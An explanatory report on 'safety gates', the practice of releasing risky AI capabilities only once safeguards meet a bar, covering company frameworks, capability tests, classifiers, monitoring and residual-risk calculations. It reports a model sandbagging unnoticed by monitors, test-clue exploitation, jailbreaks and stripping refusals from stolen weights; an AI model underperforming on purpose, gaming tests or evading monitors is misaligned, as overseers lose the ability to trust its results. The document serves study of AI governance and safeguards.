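# Safety Gates: Releasing Riskier AI Capabilities Only After Safeguards Meet a Bar

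## What a safety gate is and what it is made of

A safety gate is a rule that a company will release an AI capability, or a less restricted version of a model, only once a stated safeguard meets a stated bar. Companies that build large AI models normally offer each new one to any paying customer. Since about 2023, however, some have held back abilities that could do serious damage if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or advising on a biological weapon, until they have protections they consider good enough.

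On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic limited access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software, and allowed them to use it only for defensive work. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic made general release of such models depend on progress with safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". On 9 June, it judged its safeguards ready and released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

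Any gate of this sort has six parts: the behaviour withheld, the trigger, the safeguard, the bar, the evidence, and whoever decides. In one line:

*Release behaviour B to group G only if safeguard S meets bar R, on evidence E, as judged by D.*

The trigger, a finding about what the model can do, is not part of the line because it determines whether the rule applies at all. The description of the behaviour includes the group G, since a company can allow the same behaviour for a power company's security team but not for the public. The product's name doesn't reliably identify B. Anthropic never planned to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. The gate applied to a level of ability, which Anthropic released in June under another name. The arrangement was still in place in November 2026, when Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* described Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as one underlying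 model. Vetted organisations get it as Mythos 5.2, and everyone else gets it as Fable 5.2, with more safeguards.

The trigger in April was a set of test results. Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes one of them: Anthropic's previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic had a published policy for dangerous capabilities, but according to a footnote in the *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold it. The company decided to do so after seeing the results. A trigger can therefore be a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that the company defined in advance, or a judgement made at the time.

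Critics have disputed this trigger. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build buzz, but thought the caution was warranted here, partly because maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl were already receiving floods of genuine AI-written bug reports. Those reports show that AI models in general had become good at finding flaws, so they don't refute Schneier's claim about Mythos. Better evidence against him comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding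 bugs, and it gives more reason to hold a model back.

As for D, Anthropic made the decision itself, while in discussion with US officials. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised the worry that a private company now had the means to attack much of the world's software, and that there was now much more reason to steal the model. Any gate that a company runs alone has this drawback, however good its safeguards are.

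### Safeguards, and how people get round them

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. Companies stack several, because each fails in a different way.

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. The developer can also place classifiers around the model. These are separate AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous, or pass them to a weaker model, as Fable 5's classifiers do. Monitoring works more slowly. The company keeps records of use and searches them for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an attack split into many innocent-looking steps, and can then cut off the account. Identity checks come before these other safeguards and control who gets an account, or which version of the model the account can use.

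The same component can serve in more than one of these roles. For the April partners, Anthropic used classifiers on Mythos Preview only to flag suspicious exchanges, not to block them, because the partners needed the dangerous skills for their work. Anthropic relied mainly on vetting the partners. For a general release, where the users would be strangers, it planned to have the classifiers block exchanges.

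It is hard to decide what classifiers should block because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves defence or research as well as attack. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests by how often they are innocent. It classed requests for computer worms as prohibited use because almost nobody has a good reason to make them. It planned to block many or most requests to write exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws, because they can do great harm even though some requests are legitimate. Programmers look for flaws as part of their everyday work, so a strict classifier would produce many false positives by treating their harmless requests as dangerous.

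A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Early jailbreaks were often just a pattern of dialogue that overcame a model's refusal training. A universal jailbreak is worse because it works on most requests of a given kind, so once found, it can be reused for later misuse. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make finding them take so much time and resources that monitoring catches attackers before they succeed. This is a good reason to have layers of safeguards.

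Companies test the layers by red-teaming, in which skilled people attack the safeguards. They count the safeguards as sufficient only if the attackers fail. A failed attack shows only that those people did not get through in the time they had. Red-teaming also assumes that the attacker reaches the model through the company's own service. Someone who has the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can retrain the model until it stops refusing and run it without any classifier. A gate on use therefore depends on protecting the weights from theft, and it makes little sense for a model whose weights the developer publishes.

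### Telling a gate from its neighbours

Several other practices also keep a capability from users, and the one-line rule separates most of them from gates.

A permanent ban differs from a safety gate because meeting a safeguard standard would not lift it. Nothing in Anthropic's plan suggests that better safeguards would ever let ordinary customers use the model to write a computer worm, so that restriction is a ban, even though the model itself was released through a safety gate.

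A gate determines whether a model goes on sale, whereas a content filter acts on single requests after the model is on sale. The two are easily confused because the safeguard S is often a filter. Fable 5's classifiers are a filter, and the gate was the decision not to sell Fable 5 until those classifiers had held up in testing. A request that the filter misses lets out one bad answer, but opening the gate too early exposes every user to whatever the filter turns out to miss.

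The launch of Fable 5 also included a rollout staged because computing capacity was limited. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, subscription plans included the model until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay by use until there was enough capacity to restore it to the plans. This rule has a group and a condition, and the expected demand is a trigger of sorts. It fails the test because the condition concerns computing capacity rather than harm.

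If a company says only "not yet", outsiders have no S and no R to hold it to, so the delay is not a gate, even if the motive is good. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI developed in several sizes in 2019, is a partial case. OpenAI at first shared only the smaller versions because it believed they were less open to misuse. But it put no controls on how people used or altered those versions, and no safeguard had to become good enough before it released the larger ones, so this was a staged disclosure rather than a gate.

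The Mythos gate is a harder case because Anthropic never published its bar. In a 22 May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos, and that it would release them once it had "far stronger" ones. Six days later it spoke of "swift progress" and a wide release in the coming weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic still wrote that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. On 9 June it described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The first thing Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out was how quickly Anthropic had gone from lacking sufficient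 safeguards to releasing a public model.

These dates are consistent with an honest gate, since Anthropic may have finished the engineering work and final tests that week, but they are equally consistent with Anthropic having lowered the bar to match the safeguards. Anthropic published test results along with Fable 5, so outsiders can form a view of how strong the safeguards were in June, but they can't tell whether Anthropic had that strength in mind in April. The rule still counts as a gate because it specified a safeguard and a kind of standard, reliable prevention of misuse, and Anthropic kept the model back while it considered the standard unmet. But outsiders can hardly distinguish it from a delay with no stated condition, and have to rely on the company's word that it was more than that.

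### Where the idea came from

The first element of the modern gate is a way to let people use a model without handing it over. In a debate about which AI research to publish and which to conceal, Toby Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that concealment is too blunt for dual-use software, because no amount of information lets a user do only the good things. His example was a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users who found a substitute for the missing code could use the model without restriction, and the rest could not use it at all.

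In Shevlane's alternative, structured access, the developer keeps the model file on its own servers and lets people use the model as a tool, much as a laboratory that prints DNA to order keeps the machine and screens the orders. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls. The developer can also withdraw a capability that proves harmful, which is impossible once people have the file. Structured access is a way to withhold a behaviour from a group, but it doesn't specify when the withholding should begin or end.

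Shevlane also anticipated the complaint that such a system concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release leaves each user free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The second point is sound, but the first depends on an outside body setting those rules, and in April 2026 Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview.

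The trigger and the bar came from company policy. Anthropic (2023) put its first Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September of that year, crediting the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if, among other things, access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic could release such a model only if world-class experts had attacked it for at least "many dozens of hours" per topic and failed to extract seriously dangerous help. The board of directors had to approve changes to the policy. The policy contained all six parts of a gate, along with an early version of trusted access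 for vetted researchers. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind, but it has since dropped that pledge.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the general form. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays until they are. His worked example is more exact than most company policies. The tripwire is a model that could give someone with a college education but no deep expertise a substantial chance (he suggests above 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then offer the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions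 should not even keep the model.

This form is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects the dangerous model next year gets protections soon, and someone who never expects it gives up little beyond the cost of testing. Karnofsky acknowledged that tests can never fully exclude a dangerous ability, that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back for long, and that the approach works better against a few large catastrophes than against harms that build up from many small incidents. The policies of the time were also incomplete by his standard. Google DeepMind's, for example, listed dangerous capability levels and a range of protections but left the company to decide case by case which protections to apply at each level.

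*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a harsher objection about the "if". It argues that companies should pause now because models have crossed or come close to the tripwires a careful person would have written in 2020, such as an AI that exhibits what looks like deceptive behaviour. No company had made that commitment, so none broke a promise by carrying on, and "looks like" is too loose for a test. But the example does show how easily people get used to an ability that would have alarmed them a few years earlier, which is the best argument for writing down a trigger, with a test attached, before the model exists.

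## How labs decide that a capability is dangerous enough to gate

A company that wants to commit to gates in advance writes a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to required safeguards. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about cyberattacks, which helps explain why the policy did not require the company to hold back Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, current since 8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI that people rely on so heavily that it could sabotage important work, and one is for AI that automates research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases a known danger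 of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, so that is the easiest place to compare them.

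| Threshold | What the model can do | What crossing it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "ASL-3" protections or better, including classifiers, red-teaming and security against theft | Anthropic, which publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports |
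| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The same protections across more uses, and policy advice to governments | Anthropic, as above |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leadership decides, a board committee oversees |
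| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or go through the whole production cycle without a human | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | As for High |
| Google DeepMind, first uplift level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security measures, and an approved safety case before outside release | A governance body within the company |

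A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines matter because each new model tends to be only somewhat more helpful than the one before it. A company that compared each model with its predecessor might never find a significant increase, even after several years of improvement.

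Meta and xAI use different approaches. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and then identifies scenarios that could produce them. If a model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not enable the whole scenario, Meta keeps it in-house. Meta's senior managers make these decisions. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. This is a safeguard bar rather than a capability threshold because it measures how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so a model with very dangerous capabilities could pass. xAI runs the test itself.

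### How a company finds out

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses an "indicative threshold", a score that would suggest the model has crossed a capability threshold, and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's own leaders. One such test is TroubleshootingBench, which tests for High capability in biology. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, altered any they had taken from publications, and planted realistic mistakes for the test-taker to find. Twelve other experts then took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's September model, Astra, scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after an adjustment for the questions it refused.

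Setting a threshold is much harder at the Critical level. In one of the newer tests, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry different mammals' versions of the protein the viruses latch onto. The answers come from an unpublished experiment, so the model cannot have read them. OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that the choice was difficult. Astra's best score was 0.45. Academics could do the experiment because it posed minimal risk, but that also makes the score only indirect evidence about weapons.

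All these tests are supposed to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. Even then it treats a result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay criticizing the policy, points out that a company deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. It could estimate one by adding a safety buffer for later improvements, but OpenAI's framework has none. A buffer is right in principle, but nobody has a good way to calculate one. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin in the scale of the model. A year later Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, that its techniques could not predict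 it with confidence, and that it had used rough predictions instead.

Human experts can catch cases where a fixed scoring rule overstates or understates a model's danger. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra on getting past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders, and for the first time saw an answer earn full marks. Its specialists then read the answer and doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable enough to work.

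The most direct evidence comes from a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others attempt it without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes one conducted in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone on tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

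The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests do not translate directly into lab skill, but weaker evidence that the models were harmless. Only four people in one group and five in the other finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion, and the pooled range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial also did not cover experts pursuing something new, which the Critical level is about.

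Above all, the trial's null result cannot be applied to later models. It doesn't rule out an effect from stronger models, whereas a large effect would have suggested that stronger models have at least as large a one. When the result appeared in February 2026, the models tested were already more than six months old, and companies release new ones every few months. Even if someone repeated the trial with each generation, developers would probably have replaced the models by the time the results came out.

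Each of these methods is better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't, so the companies act when they cannot rule a crossing out. Anthropic was the first to do this on a large scale, using its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its policy at the time, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), defined these as sets of technical and operational measures and required the company to move up to a stricter set when a threshold was reached. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping novices with weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model. It called the step precautionary and provisional.

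The rule is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release the model. But it works only if the stricter safeguards are not too burdensome. Anthropic could add classifiers to Opus 4 and sell it the same day. If the rule had required it to stop development instead, the company would have had a strong incentive to conclude that it could rule the danger out.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using the levels as the general framework for its policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low at each threshold. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet specify in detail the tests and safeguards for future models. It still uses the term "ASL-3 protections" for its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

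### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Astra is the best-documented case of a model crossing a threshold in stages. OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

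On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, from tests only days old, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI tightened security around the model, began to monitor all its work as an agent, and halted internal activities that did not meet the new standard. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that it did, making Astra the first OpenAI model to receive the designation.

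The published evidence starts with ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another it recalled from a later year. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

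OpenAI's own security experts ran the trials most relevant to the threshold. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, then only monitored for safety and checked the results. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of attacks that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to do the same against the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

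Tests by an outside firm, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first condition, read literally, requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but the detailed trials that OpenAI has published cover only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's finding is also evidence that the model does not literally meet the condition, although the two sets of results are not strictly comparable because Irregular tested without internet access and OpenAI's experts allowed it. OpenAI's framework calls for a judgement on all the evidence, and the company did not claim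 that any single test was decisive. It chose the more cautious judgement. That seems right, because a model that can break into an up-to-date browser unaided in less than two days is dangerous whether or not it can do the same to many other systems.

OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra generally available on 3 September, two days after the designation, but limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Defenders were to get access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A monitoring system also checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a customer's own software runs through OpenAI's programming interface ends without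 that option.

OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, added that the limits would hinder agencies and businesses trying to secure their own systems against AI-assisted attacks.

One part of the sequence fits the written policy poorly. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and the framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when it already thought that Astra might have reached Critical. In its 1 September post, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, described what safeguards at that level must achieve, and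 judged Astra's sufficient. Some form of the trigger had been in writing more than two years before the model, but OpenAI worked out the response while Astra's release was pending.

### A threshold met on expectation

Astra's designation was based on what the model had done. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based largely on a forecast. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and explicitly said that it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

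Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold can also be crossed through a "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase. Doubling here means two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Double the rate of progress would then be a gain of about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9).

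A forecast makes more sense for this danger than for most, because faster AI research would bring all the other dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to build safeguards. A company that waited until it had measured a doubling would start preparing late. One of the tests for Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework has a similar problem. It requires a generation's worth of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

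In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

The drawback is that outsiders can hardly check an expectation. They can rerun a benchmark, but Anthropic's view of its future models depends on internal data and on plans it has commercial reasons to keep secret. If Anthropic had expected slightly less of those models, the date would have been later. The admission also partly served the company's interest, because it appeared in a filing addressed to investors, who may see rapid progress as a reason to invest as well as a warning.

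It also did not hold back any product. At this point the policy calls for ambitious security research, complete logging of AI development inside the company, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, better internal red-teaming, and a Risk Report with outside review. These are worthwhile, but none is a condition for releasing a model, so the threshold triggers preparations but is not a safety gate in the strict sense. The same is largely true at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated its November model High for self-improvement, and at that level its framework requires only security controls.

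### What critics object to, and what the companies reply

Many of the thresholds are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't specify whether a model reaches High in biology by enabling 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or only by enabling all of them. In cybersecurity, High requires the model to automate attacks, although a model that only made human attackers much faster would also be alarming. More exact wording is possible, as in Holden Karnofsky's suggested tripwire, which specifies a chance of success, a budget and a time limit.

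Anthropic replies that it cannot yet predict which evaluations will show whether a capability is dangerous enough to gate, and that flexible wording leaves room to learn. It acknowledges the drawback that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

Anthropic's revisions suggest that a threshold can be made more precise, though it is not always obvious whether the change makes it stricter or looser. In February 2026, its threshold for novel weapons was a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised this in May. By July, the model had to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, for a team with millions of dollars, and the damage had only to be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold is much easier to test, because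 evaluators can ask whether the team still needs the specialist. It covers less severe harm, but a model probably has to be more capable to cross it. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. The change came two weeks before the release of Fable 5, and an outsider cannot tell whether the new wording made any difference to that model.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. For Astra, OpenAI retired the two benchmarks it had used to recognise High capability in cybersecurity, because models now score near the top, and it is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench too. Tests can also contain clues to the answer. In one biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was just one from a setting in the test environment whose name included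 "single_true".

OpenAI replaces tests that are no longer useful with material the model cannot have seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test added in November in which the model predicts 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Such material is expensive and scarce, and so few items can give only a rough score.

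A model that recognises a test and holds back would be a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model, when told to underperform, could do so without the monitors noticing. It was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this under instruction, and that Astra was less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. In principle, OpenAI's framework deals with underperformance by having the company either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

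A model can hide an ability, but it cannot fake a working attack on a browser. The possibility of hiding therefore casts doubt on the finding that Astra fell short of Critical in biology, but not on its Critical rating in cybersecurity. On the protein-binding test, Astra scored zero, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. Flaws in the test may well explain the zero. But once a developer knows that its model can underperform unnoticed, a low score needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

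Finally, the company that wants to sell the model decides whether it is dangerous. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and outside testing takes place if the company considers it warranted. An earlier version of the framework promised independent audits, and the critical essay accuses OpenAI of ignoring that promise. The essay advises assuming that OpenAI will do whatever its leaders want. Companies acting in good faith also make mistakes. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

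OpenAI and Anthropic both point to what they publish and to the access they give outsiders. OpenAI published an awkward finding from the outside firm Irregular alongside its own more dramatic ones. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

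The Astra case is some evidence that a company will declare a threshold crossed even when doing so is against its interests. But OpenAI also decided what would follow, and the model was on general sale 27 days after the first warning. A company has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous if it can also decide that its own safeguards are sufficient.

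## How good a safeguard must be before a capability is released

A company can define "sufficient" safeguards by a list of measures it must install, a score the safeguards must reach in tests, or a limit on residual risk, which is the risk that remains given how well the safeguards actually work. Most company policies mix these, and the same safeguards can meet one bar and miss another.

### Lists, scores and limits on risk

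A list of safeguards is the easiest bar to check. Anthropic lists its protections against known chemical and biological weapons in the system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. They include real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty for jailbreaks, ways to respond quickly to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model weights. An auditor could confirm that each item exists without learning whether the classifiers work. A company in a hurry can also satisfy a list with weak versions of each item.

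A performance score measures the share of attacks that the safeguards block, or the effort it takes to break through. xAI's limit of one restricted question in 20 is one such score, and anyone who has the questions can repeat the test. But the result covers only the attacks in the test. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on Fable 5's final safeguards, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. Red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got past the same safeguards and obtained answers to such requests.

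Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard is better in this respect, because the testers can adapt as real attackers would. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. If someone has specified what the attackers must achieve, a test can clearly show that a safeguard fails this standard.

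A limit on residual risk comes closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to check. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model at the High level. The word "sufficiently" lets the company stop before the risk is as small as possible, and it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. If red-teamers broke the safeguards in an hour, OpenAI could reply that its monitoring would have caught a real attacker, or that the answers they obtained were not useful enough to matter. Either reply might be true, and both are consistent with the requirement.

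A company could set a testable bar by treating its safeguards as insufficient if any of five expert teams, each given a week and $20,000, gets complete help with a listed task before the company closes the team's accounts. People could dispute these numbers, but everyone would know afterwards whether the safeguards had passed.

Anthropic's wording has a similar weakness. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to be low with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. This assessment is candid, but a company could write "low, but higher than before" about every new model for years, and without a ceiling nobody could tell when the risk was no longer low.

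### Working out what is left

A simple formula makes the parts of residual risk visible:

*residual risk = attempts × chance of getting through undetected × chance that the help makes the difference × harm*

An attempt means one person's whole effort, which may run to many messages. These numbers are invented for illustration. In a year, 200 people seek help with a serious cyberattack. Each tries up to 50 times, and each try has a 1 percent chance of getting past the classifiers. For one in 100 of those who get through, the help makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, at a cost of $100 million.

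If the company's only safeguard is classifiers that stop 99 percent of tries, the chance that an attacker fails 50 times in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5 percent. The other 39.5 percent of attackers, or 79 people, get through, and the expected harm is 79 × 0.01 × $100 million = $79 million a year.

If there is a 10 percent chance that the company closes the account after each blocked try, the typical attacker gets only about nine tries, and the chance of success falls to 9.1 percent. Monitoring can also catch people who have got through, before they have all the help they need.

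| Safeguards (all figures invented) | One attacker's chance of getting through undetected | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers only | 39.5% | $79 million |
| Classifiers and account bans | 9.1% | $18 million |
| The same, with monitoring that stops 80% of those who get through | 1.8% | $3.7 million |
| The same, but each attacker can open five accounts in turn | 8.8% | $18 million |

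Bans and monitoring cut the harm by a factor of about 20 without any improvement in the classifier. But if each attacker can open five accounts in turn, the harm rises almost fivefold, from $3.7 million to $18 million, so the value of a ban depends on how well identity checks stop banned attackers from opening new accounts.

The formula also shows why universal jailbreaks worry companies. If someone publishes one that gets everyone past both the classifiers and the monitoring, and the company takes a week to fix it, about four of the year's 200 attackers get through in that week. That adds roughly $3.8 million, more than the third arrangement allows in all the other weeks combined. The bar should therefore include how quickly a company can fix a jailbreak, and Anthropic promised to update its defences quickly if a universal one became public.

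A more capable model changes the third term, the probability that its help makes the difference. If that probability is five times as high, the residual risk is also five times as high with the same safeguards. The developer would then need better safeguards to stay within a limit on risk, but not to meet a fixed list or score.

Real values for these terms are scarce. The best published evidence on detection comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Anthropic's system prompts the model to briefly assess whether the conversation is harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations.

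Those figures are encouraging, but they can't be used directly in the formula because they measure agreement with another AI system, which leaves out any misuse that both systems miss. Flagging a conversation also helps only if someone acts on it in time. With a million harmless conversations a day (another invented number), a 1 percent error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, far too many to answer with automatic bans.

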